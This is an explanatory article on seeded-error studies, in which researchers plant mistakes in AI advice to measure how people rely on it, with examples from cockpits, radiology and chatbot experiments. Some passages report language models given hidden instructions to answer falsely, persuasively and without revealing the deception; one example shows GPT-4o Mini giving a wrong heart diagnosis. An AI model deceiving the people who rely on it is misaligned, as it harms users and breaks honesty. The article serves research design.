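# Deliberately Seeded Errors in AI Advice: Designing, Justifying and Interpreting Studies of Human Reliance

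## What a seeded-error study is

A seeded-error study is an experiment on how people use advice from an AI system, in which the researchers deliberately put some of the mistakes into the advice. Because they know beforehand which advice is wrong, they can count how often people follow it. Psychologists used the method in flight simulators in the 1990s, and medical researchers later applied it to diagnostic software. Researchers now also use it to test how readily people follow advice from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

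### The parts of a study

In an invented example, a doctor reads ten X-rays of injured wrists. A program has drawn a box around every bone it classes as broken and left the other images unmarked. The doctor decides whether each wrist has a fracture to treat. The researchers have altered three of the images, adding a box to each of two healthy wrists and removing the box from one broken wrist. The doctor rejects one of the false boxes, accepts the other, and sends home the patient with the unmarked fracture.

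The wrists are the cases. To tell whether the advice is wrong, the researchers need to know the correct answer for each case independently of both the doctor and the program, perhaps from a later CT scan. The boxes and blanks are the advice, and the three that the researchers changed are the altered advice. The outcome is what the doctor decides. The error rate is the share of the advice that is wrong, which the researchers set at three in ten. It is easy to confuse with the acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong suggestions that the doctor followed, here two out of three.

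The study also needs a comparison condition, in which other doctors read the same images with no boxes. Suppose that forty doctors read these wrists with the boxes and that they, too, follow two thirds of the wrong suggestions. Perhaps they make some of those mistakes because the three wrists are hard to read. The researchers therefore give the images without boxes to forty other doctors, who misread the three wrists a third of the time. This rate is the unaided baseline, and it means that about half of the mistakes in the first group would have happened without any program.

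The three altered suggestions are seeded errors. A natural error is one that a real AI system makes without being instructed or altered to make it. Researchers can seed errors without using an AI system at all. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists believed that the suggestions they received came from a newly developed AI product, but the system was simulated. Researchers can also start with a working system and corrupt it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put plausible false statements into a chatbot's answers while 77 people ranked survival items for a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. They then checked how many of the false statements appeared in the finished work. Researchers can study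 natural errors too. Bean and colleagues, whose experiment is among the recent ones tabulated in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), gave members of the public a language model as a medical assistant and studied the mistakes it made across ten clinical scenarios.

### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behavior that an observer can record. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) insist on the difference because someone may think little of a system and still have to use it. The wrist study measures reliance by counting the boxes the doctors accepted. A questionnaire at the end asking how dependable they found the program would measure trust, so it could not replace that count.

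Over-reliance has two current definitions, and Liu and colleagues quote both. The broad definition is "users accepting incorrect AI recommendations". The narrow definition also requires that the person "would have made a better choice on their own". Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) use the narrow definition in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*.

The choice between the broad and narrow senses affects how many people count as over-reliant. If a doctor decides that a healthy wrist is broken, then sees the false box and keeps to that decision, this is over-reliance in the broad sense but not in the narrow sense, because the doctor was wrong before the advice arrived. To know whether someone was already wrong, researchers must collect an answer before showing the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did so at least in part.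 Even so, researchers have not settled on one definition. Ten of the 22 experiments scored any accepted error as over-reliance, and another ten used measures that leave out people who were wrong from the start. The broad sense is a more convenient default because it requires only a wrong suggestion and a decision, but a percentage of "over-reliant" participants means little unless the reader knows which definition the study used.

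Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other available evidence, even when the suggestion is wrong. It is an explanation of the behaviour that "over-reliance" describes. The term applies only when the person has other evidence, as the doctor does, who can look at the bone on the X-ray. A person who follows a wrong answer with no means of checking it has relied on bad advice but has not shown automation bias.

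### False alerts and missing alerts

The altered wrist images can lead to two kinds of error. A doctor who treats a healthy wrist because of a false box makes an error of commission, which means following a wrong recommendation. A doctor who overlooks a fracture whose box the researchers removed makes an error of omission, which means missing a problem that the system did not flag.

The psychologist Linda Skitka, working with NASA, tested for both in an experiment. *Automation*, her final report to the agency, describes 80 students who flew eight short flights on a desktop simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told this half that the aid could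 miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. She arranged for the aid to miss six of 100 events and, on six other occasions, to recommend an action that the instruments contradicted.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Any button press, even a wrong one, counted as noticing the event, so the measure was lenient. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but her reported mean of 2.44 misses out of six implies 59%.) The aided students also made commission errors, obeying an average of 3.92 of the six false directives, or about 65%. One student obeyed none of them, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six.

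Skitka had no comparison group for the false directives, reasoning that nobody can obey a directive that was never given. That reasoning would not apply to the wrist images, where a doctor who sees no boxes can still mistake a healthy bone for a broken one. The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so they followed it into error even though they underrated it. The aided group still did better over the whole session, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. Had Skitka reported only the twelve seeded errors, a reader might have wrongly concluded that the students would do better at this task without the aid.

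Later medical experiments made the same distinction. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants wrote prescriptions with software that warned of dangerous orders, and the researchers planted both false warnings and missing ones. Correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software gave no warning, participants overlooked 28.7% more prescribing errors than in a control condition with no decision support. Omission errors were more common than commission errors in this study, though the difference was statistically significant at only one of three levels of task difficulty. In Skitka's simulator, false directives misled more people, so neither kind of error is consistently more common.

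Omission is the harder of the two to detect in data, because people also miss things when they work alone, and a missed fracture doesn't show whether the AI contributed. Researchers therefore need a baseline of how people perform without the AI. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, the median share of cancers they found fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. Without the baseline, the 39% might only have meant that these cancers were faint.

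Whether an error counts as omission or commission also depends on the display. If the wrist program printed "no fracture" under the image of the broken wrist instead of leaving it blank, a doctor who agreed would be following a wrong statement, and many researchers would classify the same missed fracture as an error of commission.

### From cockpits to language models

The method grew out of concern about automation in airliners. By the 1990s, flight computers were calculating routes and diagnosing faults. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised "glass" cockpits fly simulated scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. In one event from this line of work, the pilots' actions contradicted their stated beliefs. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the researchers programmed the alerting display to show a false engine-fire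 message on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, having reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine. On the questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without further signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

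Researchers soon used seeded errors to test remedies too. In a second experiment, Skitka put 144 students in the simulator, some alone and some in pairs, and varied their training. Adding a second crew member, showing the word "Verify" on the display, and telling participants they must check every directive made no difference. Only explaining the two kinds of error beforehand helped, and it reduced only commission errors. Participants given that explanation obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six false directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Every group had the aid, so these results don't show how people with the aid compare with people working unaided.

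Medical researchers adopted the design as software began to read images and check prescriptions. Sánchez considers the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias among the studies he reviewed. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

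A language model can argue for wrong advice, whereas a cockpit alert is only a line of text that a pilot can check against a gauge. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to argue for an assigned answer to questions in physics, logic and probability, for up to five minutes each. One version of the model argued for the correct answer every time, another half of the time and a third never. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned to discount the model that was always wrong, following it 21% of the time, against 67% for the one that was always right. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong still persuaded participants in 48% of cases. Wrong advice can mislead experts too. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked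 through six written cases, and those whose language model gave deliberately wrong suggestions in three of them reasoned less accurately. Because the trial included no untrained physicians, its results can't show whether the training helped.

### Three recurring questions

Anyone who plans or reads such a study has to ask whether the errors need to be planted, whether planting them is fair to the participants, and whether people's responses to planted errors predict their responses to real ones.

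Researchers usually justify seeding on the grounds that real errors are too rare. If the wrist program were wrong once in a hundred images, a doctor reading ten would have about a one-in-ten chance of seeing any mistake, and the researchers would have to show each doctor some 300 wrists to expect three. Seeding also lets them show everyone the same mistake. Liu and colleagues seeded errors because they wanted them to resemble a language model's own while keeping control of their content and placement. The argument from rarity weakens as the real error rate rises. Where a system already errs often, as language models do on some tasks, researchers may be able to collect the mistakes they need.

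The method raises a question of fairness because it usually involves withholding something from participants. Jones and colleagues stated on their consent form that the study required some deception and that a full explanation would follow. Skitka's students knew that the aid could fail, though not when, and most of them followed it anyway, so a study can sometimes work with less concealment than its designers fear. The problem is more serious outside the laboratory. Hunter and colleagues propose the reliance drill, an exercise in which an organisation tests whether its staff recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice. Their worked example is healthcare, where a planted mistake that nobody catches could reach a patient.

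Prediction is the least settled of the three. Sánchez notes that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would produce, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. He takes the mammography result as proof that radiologists are susceptible, not as an estimate of how often they go wrong in routine screening. The wider literature has similar gaps. Of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. It is also unclear which way the artificial setting biases the results. A doctor who sees three false boxes in ten images may grow suspicious and check everything, or may not bother to look twice because no patient is waiting.

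## Choosing where the errors come from

Researchers studying how people handle wrong AI advice can obtain that advice in five ways. They can wait for a real system to err, select cases on which it has already erred, use a poor model, alter a good model's output, or script all the advice themselves. These options are listed from least to most artificial, and researchers usually choose a more artificial one to gain control or save time.

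### Waiting for errors

The most realistic studies record what people do with a working tool in their ordinary jobs. The stakes and the mix of cases are real, but the researchers control neither. A hospital scan usually gets one reading, so nobody learns what the same doctor would have decided without the advice. The correct answer may also emerge months later or never. Researchers can avoid these two problems by bringing the tool into a laboratory and giving it cases with known answers, without changing its output.

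Even then, errors may arrive slowly. Suppose a tool errs on 4% of cases and the researchers want each reader to meet 12 wrong suggestions. They need an average of 12 ÷ 0.04 = 300 cases, which at three minutes each is 15 hours of reading. Nearly half of all 300-case sets would contain fewer than 12 errors, so to be 90% sure of getting at least 12, the researchers would need about 410 cases. If they instead plant 12 errors among 40 cases, the reader finishes in two hours.

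The gap widens as systems improve, because halving the error rate doubles the wait while the planted study still takes two hours.

| Tool's error rate | Cases needed for 12 errors | Reading time per person | Time with 12 errors planted in 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100 | 5 hours | 2 hours |
| 4% | 300 | 15 hours | 2 hours |
| 2% | 600 | 30 hours | 2 hours |
| 1% | 1,200 | 60 hours | 2 hours |
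| 0.5% | 2,400 | 120 hours | 2 hours |

These hours cover only the readings with AI. If the same people also read every case without AI as a baseline, and work at the same speed, the hours double, and the 4% row becomes 30 hours versus 4.

Some tools err often enough, on cases that people read quickly enough, to make planting unnecessary. Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, had 13 US physicians read 750 images with and without a commercial tool that flags eight kinds of abnormality. The tool disagreed with the expert reference standard in 12% of cases, and the physicians spent an average of 23 seconds on an image when they had its help. At that pace a reader meets 12 errors in about 40 minutes. The physicians followed the tool in 70% of its misses and 76% of its false alarms. (The percentages do not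 quite add up, since the paper also has them rejecting 30% of the false alarms.)

Those shares do not separate mistakes the tool caused from those the physicians would have made anyway. Without it, they missed almost half of the abnormalities. The setting was also partly artificial, because the researchers had enriched the images so that a third were abnormal. Authors from Sonio, the company behind the tool, took part in the study.

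Natural errors can also leave researchers with too little to analyse. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists interpreted 500 brain MRI reports alone and then with DeepSeek-R1, a large language model. The model's support changed the diagnosis in 128 cases, 104 for the better and 24 for the worse. A researcher comparing two ways of warning radiologists about bad advice would have only those 24 harmful changes to split between the two warnings.

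### Selecting a real system's failures

The table compares planting only with waiting, which makes planting look more necessary than it is. Researchers can run the tool on 300 archived cases without taking up any reader's time. If the correct answers are on file, they can find the tool's 12 errors and combine them with 28 of its correct outputs. The resulting 40-case study also takes two hours, and its only errors are ones the tool actually made.

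Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) selected errors this way in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. They took 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels from a Munich outpatient practice that routinely uses a commercial program, mdbrain, to detect aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). In ten scans, the program had marked at least one false aneurysm, usually a normal loop or branching point. In the other ten, it had marked a real aneurysm and made no false marks.

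Nine radiologists read every scan twice, once with the program's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. Three were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology experience, three were board-certified radiologists, and three were certified neuroradiologists. None of them knew the study's design or the mix of cases. The researchers first showed them five correct detections to build trust, and told them to look at the program's marks before the original images. For each stretch of artery, the radiologists rated whether an aneurysm was present, from 1 (certainly not) to 4 (certainly), and recommended any follow-up.

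The false marks raised suspicion overall, and the residents accounted for most of the change. They rated 19 of the 30 falsely marked spots as certainly clear without the marks, but only 7 with them. The board-certified radiologists' count fell from 18 to 14, which was not statistically significant, and the neuroradiologists' count stayed at 19. The residents also recommended follow-up MRI for 21 of the false findings, up from 9, while the other two groups' recommendations barely changed.

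The program also helped. Across all readers, the share of real aneurysms found rose from 88% to 97% and the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds, while the share of aneurysm-free patients correctly cleared stayed at 79%. Among residents, the share of aneurysms found rose from 69% to 100%.

The comparison by experience is weaker than these figures suggest. Each group's 30 ratings came from three people looking at the same ten findings, so the neuroradiologists' steadiness may be particular to those three people. The reference standard was the agreement of two senior neuroradiologists, and a catheter angiogram, the usual gold standard, confirmed only one case. Kim and colleagues add that readers who are told to look for aneurysms in a study probably search more carefully than they would on a busy shift. The study also included no aneurysm that the program had missed, so it could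 not show how readers respond to that kind of error.

The selection may have left out some of the most misleading errors. The researchers found candidate scans by searching the text of radiology reports, which is more likely to turn up a false mark that the original radiologist recognised and described than one that the radiologist believed.

### How selection changes the mix of cases

Choosing failures makes them more common than they are in practice, and it can also distort what an alert means. Every scan in the aneurysm study carried a mark. Kim and colleagues estimate what would happen in a population where 2% of people have an aneurysm, taking typical accuracy figures from an earlier review of such systems. About 16.2% of all evaluations would be false alarms, and the same figures imply that a system would mark only about 18% of scans. Roughly one marked scan in ten would contain a real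 aneurysm. (The paper gives 11.3%, or one in nine, but its own inputs yield 10.1%.)

In the study, the AI's marks were correct on half of the marked scans. The readers therefore saw false alarms about three times as often as they would in practice, but each mark was also about five times as likely to be right. A radiologist who learned from experience how far to trust a mark would reach different conclusions in the study and in practice. Adding scans that the AI correctly left unmarked would bring the mix closer to practice but make the sessions longer.

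A similar distortion may affect *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, in which 11 of 22 physicians read 16 written cases, each with a real system's list of ten possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was missing from exactly eight of the lists, so these physicians saw the system fail in half their cases, whether or not the split was deliberate.

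Selection has another problem, which adjusting the mix cannot fix. Cases that a system gets wrong are often hard for people too. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes an older mammography study in which Alberdi and colleagues gave one group of readers a detection program and another group none. When the program missed a cancer, readers who had it found the cancer 21% of the time, compared with 46% for those without it. The program did harm, but unaided readers also missed the cancer more than half the time. To learn how wrong advice affects people on cases they would normally get right, researchers may have to insert the wrong advice themselves.

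### Poor models, altered output and scripts

Researchers who rely on a poor model's own mistakes control its overall quality but not which cases it gets wrong. The model might be less accurate than the best available, or badly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence does not match how often it is right. Dell'Acqua varied quality this way in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés for a software job. He randomly assigned them a perfect AI, a high-performing one, a weaker one or none, and told them which kind they had. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applicants less accurately than those with the weaker one, spent less time on the résumés and accepted the recommended candidate more readily.

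Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model of effort in which a recruiter checks a résumé only when the AI's signal leaves enough doubt to justify the work. A more precise AI leaves such doubt less often, so the recruiter checks less and a larger share of the AI's remaining errors gets through. If he is right, using a weaker AI to collect errors faster also makes people more watchful, and the study might underestimate how often people follow the better system's rarer mistakes. However, the recruiters knew which AI they had, so the label may account for some of the difference.

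Researchers can also choose a model with a particular flaw. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), clinicians in 13 US states judged the causes of acute respiratory failure with the help of AI predictions. Three of the predictions were systematically biased, according to AHRQ, the federal agency for healthcare research. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some clinicians saw explanations showing that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations did not help them recover from the drop in performance that the bias caused. With a consistent flaw, researchers can test whether people discover why a system fails, which they cannot do with a handful of unrelated errors.

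Altering output gives researchers control over individual errors. They can leave most of a system's advice intact, as Liu and colleagues did when they added false statements to a chatbot's answers. However, the errors are only as realistic as the researchers can make them. The method also lets researchers vary one property of the errors at a time, even when those properties occur together in a real system. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) induced one, three or five errors in a set of ten AI-generated diagrams and placed them on the simplest or the most complex ones. Their 577 participants watched the results, then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them 50 cents. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors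 fell on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

The researchers could not have controlled where a real diagram generator made its errors, so they could not have varied number and difficulty independently. In exchange for this control, they measured something narrower than over-reliance. Participants saw the tool fail for a hypothetical user and decided whether to pay for it, but never had to catch a wrong answer in their own work.

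When researchers script all the advice, they remove the AI system. They decide what is right, what is wrong and how the advice looks, so the result may not behave like a system anyone would build. Some try to borrow a plausible pattern of failure. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of trauma clinicians, placed the wrong recommendations on treatments that a statistical model rated as borderline. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), the scripted system failed only in certain weather, because real algorithms tend to fail on unfamiliar or degraded data. The researchers could then test whether people noticed the failures and whether they worked out when to expect them.

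Bernstein and colleagues scripted an AI for six radiologists reading 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer. They made 12 of the AI's results wrong, with eight false alarms and four missed cancers, and used the same results in three sessions while varying the presentation. The radiologists' miss rate for those four cancers was 2.7% without AI, and between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no cancer, depending on the presentation. The researchers excluded one of the six radiologists for doubting the cover story, so the rates rest on only 20 decisions per session, with five radiologists judging four cancers each. Such an exclusion would have been less likely with a real AI system.

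Bernstein and colleagues gave control as their reason for not using a real AI, which is a better reason here than the rarity of real errors would have been. They cite figures showing that real chest X-ray systems typically detect 87% of abnormal images and clear 89% of normal ones. A system that performed at that level on these 90 images would have made about 11 errors. The researchers could have recorded its output once and reused it in every session, but they could not have chosen which images it got wrong or set the exact split between false alarms and misses.

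### What most studies use

Simulating the AI is the less common approach in at least one part of the field. The review by Raees and Papangelis includes 15 experiments that used an actual model, compared with the seven that simulated one. The actual models include logistic regression and other simple classifiers as well as neural networks. These 15 experiments did not necessarily let errors occur at their natural rate, because Raees and Papangelis classified them by what produced the advice, not by how the researchers chose the cases. Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for full peer-reviewed papers published since 2018, and most of what they found came from conferences and journals on human-computer interaction, so the balance may be different in medicine.

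Nearly all of the reviewed experiments tested lay people or crowd workers, which weakens the argument that studies without seeded errors would need sessions that are too long. Long sessions are a serious obstacle for radiologists, but these studies recruited about 309 people on average. If 309 people each judge ten cases with a tool that errs 4% of the time, they will see about 124 wrong suggestions in total. That may be enough to estimate how often the group follows bad advice on average, but not to identify which individuals are prone to follow it.

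### When seeding is justified

Seeding errors is scientifically justified when a study needs wrong advice that a real system's recorded output cannot supply. To check whether this is the case, researchers should first estimate how many errors of the relevant kind the system will make in the time their participants have. If there will be enough, they can use those errors as they occur. If not, they should look for more in an archive of cases with known answers, and mix these with correct and unmarked cases in realistic proportions.

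Researchers have good reason to seed errors if the system does not exist yet or no archive of real errors is available. Seeding is also justified if they must hold the case fixed and change only the advice, for example by showing the same X-ray to some doctors with a correct result and to others with a wrong one. A third reason is to vary one property of the errors while holding the others constant, as Anthis and colleagues did with number and difficulty. If a real system is available, altering a few of its outputs is better than scripting all of them, because the rest of the advice stays authentic.

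The rarity of real errors is seldom enough on its own to justify seeding them. Given the accuracy figures that Kim and colleagues use, a detection program would miss an aneurysm in fewer than two of every 1,000 people screened. A reader would have to read some 5,700 scans, which would take more than 200 hours, to encounter ten misses. But the same program would miss about 9% of aneurysms, so researchers could expect to find ten real misses by running it on about 114 archived scans of patients known to have one.

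## Writing the wrong advice

A study's result depends heavily on how researchers write the seeded errors. If the false box in the wrist study surrounds an obviously intact bone, doctors will reject it and look vigilant, but the same doctors may accept it and look careless if it surrounds a faint shadow that specialists argue about. Researchers can guard against both problems by building each error from a correct piece of advice and trying it out on people before the study begins.

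### From correct advice to a mistake

Researchers start by establishing the correct answer from evidence that doesn't depend on whoever writes the advice, such as a later scan or a panel of specialists who judge the case separately. If the specialists disagree, researchers should drop the case, because a participant who follows the "wrong" advice may simply agree with some of the specialists.

The researchers then choose the kind of error. Suppose the wrist program writes that the scaphoid, a small bone near the base of the thumb, is broken, and that the patient needs a cast and another X-ray in two weeks. The researchers could reverse the conclusion and call the bone intact. They could keep the conclusion and add a false supporting fact, such as an earlier fracture that the patient never had. They could leave out a necessary step, such as the second X-ray. Or they could misstate the confidence,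 for example by claiming 99% certainty of a break when specialists can barely see the line on the X-ray.

This choice limits what the study can measure. A wrong conclusion gives a simple outcome, because the doctor either treats the fracture or doesn't. A false supporting fact may leave the decision unchanged, so researchers have to look for it in what participants write, as Liu and colleagues did when they searched finished work for planted statements. When a step is deleted, participants have no statement to doubt. Confidence can be misplaced whether the advice is right or wrong, so researchers can vary it separately from correctness. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* lists one such experiment, in which Zhou and colleagues gave people confident wrong answers to trivia questions, with and without phrases about how certain the answer was. None of the studies in that review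 varied the subject of the advice within a single experiment, so it is unclear whether people check a medical claim more carefully than a claim about a car.

Researchers must also decide how severe the errors should be. Severity can mean how far the advice departs from the truth or how much harm would follow from acting on it, and the two are easy to confuse. A misplaced decimal point in a drug dose is a small change to the text but could be fatal. Hunter and colleagues recommend setting severity by what the organisation needs from the task. If any mistake ruins the work, a minor one is enough for a test. If speed matters too, the mistake should be bad enough to outweigh the time the AI saves. If nobody can say in advance how bad that is, they suggest planting a range of mistakes, from slight to obvious. Missing an obvious mistake is much stronger evidence of over-reliance than missing a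 slight one.

Finally, each wrong version needs a correct version of the same length and tone, which other participants see for the same case. Otherwise, a difference in length or tone might explain the result. Including an explanation in only one version could also affect the result, because explanations can raise reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*.

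### Checking that people can catch it

Specialists who did not write the error should rate it before anyone uses it. They can judge whether it is definitely wrong, whether a real system might plausibly make it, and how much harm it could do. They are less able to judge whether participants will notice it, because they know too much.

Researchers need to pilot the case without any AI, using people like the eventual participants. One group works through the case with no advice, to give an unaided baseline. Another group reads the wrong advice as an ordinary text, with no mention of AI, and looks for mistakes. If people who are looking for a mistake cannot find it, participants who are not expecting one have little chance. A few run-throughs of the full task will then reveal errors so obvious that everyone rejects them. Researchers have also vetted cases in more elaborate pilots, including intensive-care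 simulations.

A seeded error can separate careful participants from careless ones, or a useful safeguard from a useless one, only if some people catch it and others miss it. Suppose a study tests whether a training course helps doctors check AI advice. Trained and untrained doctors will all accept an error that nobody could catch with the information available, and they will all reject a glaring one. In both cases the course will appear useless. When a share *p* of participants accept an error, the variance in their responses is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when half accept it, about 0.05 when one in twenty does, and zero when everybody or nobody does.

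Following an error that nobody could catch is also not over-reliance in the narrow sense, because the person would not have done better alone. A glaring error is useful only for identifying participants who are not reading at all.

Piloting makes acceptance rates harder to interpret, though. If researchers keep only the errors that about half of their pilot participants accept, an acceptance rate near 50% in the main study is partly a result of that selection. The study can still show that one group does better than another on these errors. But its acceptance rate is a poor guide to how many of a real system's mistakes people would accept, because those mistakes were not selected in the same way.

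### Editing, instructing and running a live chatbot

Editing a real system's output by hand gives researchers the most control over the wording, but it is slow, and a partial edit can leave clues. If they change a diagnosis but not the explanation under it, the explanation may still point to the right answer. Hunter and colleagues consider hand editing feasible for a drill but hard to scale, and prefer to have a language model impair its own answers where this works.

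Hunter and colleagues' demonstration uses an exam question about a 35-year-old woman who is increasingly short of breath. Her lungs are clear, and her doctor hears "wide splitting" of the second heart sound, in which its two parts are further apart than usual. The correct answer from the five options is an atrial septal defect, a hole between the heart's upper chambers. GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, typically got this right. The researchers then added a hidden instruction to give a false answer with a very short explanation, to make the explanation "as convincing as possible", and not to reveal the deception. The model then answered aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Its explanation was that the condition makes the heart work harder and so changes the timing of the heart sounds.

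The same instruction can produce wrong answers to hundreds of questions, but it doesn't control how hard each error is to detect, so researchers still have to rate and pilot each answer. If they generate the answers in advance and discard the poor ones, they can at least show every participant the same text.

Researchers who use a live chatbot give up that uniformity so that participants can ask questions in their own words. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, built GPT-4o into an online questionnaire containing seven reasoning puzzles. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct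 answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale. The chatbot could discuss anything else freely, and participants could consult it as much or as little as they liked.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people took part in a university laboratory, and about two thirds of them had access to the chatbot. This group opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and its advice was wrong, they followed the advice 79.8% of the time. Across all puzzles, including those where they never opened the chatbot, they answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People without the chatbot answered 45.8% correctly.

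The 79.8% acceptance rate exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because people without it already got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and its wrong answer was the one that people tend to think of by themselves. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points, is a fairer measure of the harm. A designer who wants the acceptance rate to measure influence should pick a wrong answer that people seldom choose unaided.

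The baseline also complicates the third experiment, an online study of 450 people. Some of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They followed wrong advice 58% of the time, compared with 80% for the others. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. But the incentives and feedback also improved people's unaided reasoning. On a puzzle that each participant did without the chatbot, accuracy was 64.2% in the rewarded group and 42.4% in the other. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, accuracy was 45.5% and 30.7%. The rewarded participants rejected more wrong advice, yet their accuracy fell further from its unaided level, by about 19 points compared with about 12 for the others.

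A live chatbot needs more supervision than a fixed text. Participants may get the correct answer by rephrasing the question or asking the chatbot to check its reasoning, so researchers have to read the conversations afterwards to confirm that each person received the intended error. They also have to decide in advance how the chatbot should respond to challenges, because one that concedes at the first objection presents a very different test from one that can defend its answer for five minutes, as the model in the experiment by Jones and colleagues could.

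Another risk with both instructed and live errors is that a model may write more persuasively when told to mislead than when it is merely mistaken. The explanation for a natural error, one the model makes without being told to, may contain a slip that reveals the mistake or a hesitation that prompts the reader to check. An instruction to be convincing could remove both. If so, people would follow instructed errors more often than natural ones, and a study would overstate the danger. The difference may be small, since natural errors can be as fluent and confident as correct answers. Researchers can reduce the risk by giving the model the same instruction to be convincing when it writes the correct versions, or by specifying the mistake without asking for persuasion. They can also include a few natural errors from the same model for comparison, if they have them.

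### One error in each of three tasks

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied plans, the lists of steps that some AI tools display before they carry out a request. They specified four kinds of planning error: a missing step, unnecessary steps, an inappropriate or illogical step, and steps in the wrong order. Their 214 online participants each reviewed plans for five writing tasks, along with the drafts based on them, and wrote feedback on any problems.

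The researchers used three of the four types of error, once each. The plan for analysing product reviews contained an incorrect step, the plan for reorganising the minutes of a council meeting lacked a step, and the plan for summarising a news article included irrelevant steps. The plans for a library notice and a persuasive essay had no planted error. GPT-4o wrote all the plans and drafts in advance, with an instruction naming the type of error where one was needed. The researchers checked the output by hand, made sure that any error in a plan also appeared in its draft, and showed every participant the same text. Real tools may add or remove a mistake between plan and draft, but the researchers left this out to keep the task manageable.

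The study tested prompts meant to make people stop and think. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group received both prompts, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". The paper concludes that the assumptions prompt reduced over-reliance the most.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. People who received the assumptions prompt accepted the fewest faulty plans, but the difference was statistically significant only against the group that considered a failed step. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so this comparison does not show that the assumptions prompt is better than no prompt. A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with the raw results. In that analysis, the assumptions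 group gave less accurate feedback than the control group, and people did better on the tasks with errors, whereas in the raw results they did worse. Both contradictions would disappear if the researchers had accidentally coded accurate answers as inaccurate in that analysis.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge a separate problem with the design. Accuracy differed significantly between every pair of tasks, but the missing step was always in the council minutes and the irrelevant steps were always in the news summary, so the differences could come from how hard the errors were to spot or how hard the documents were to read. The researchers therefore make no claim about which kinds of error are easier to detect. Participants also never reviewed a correct plan for the product reviews, the minutes or the news article, so any comparison of faulty and sound plans also compares different tasks.

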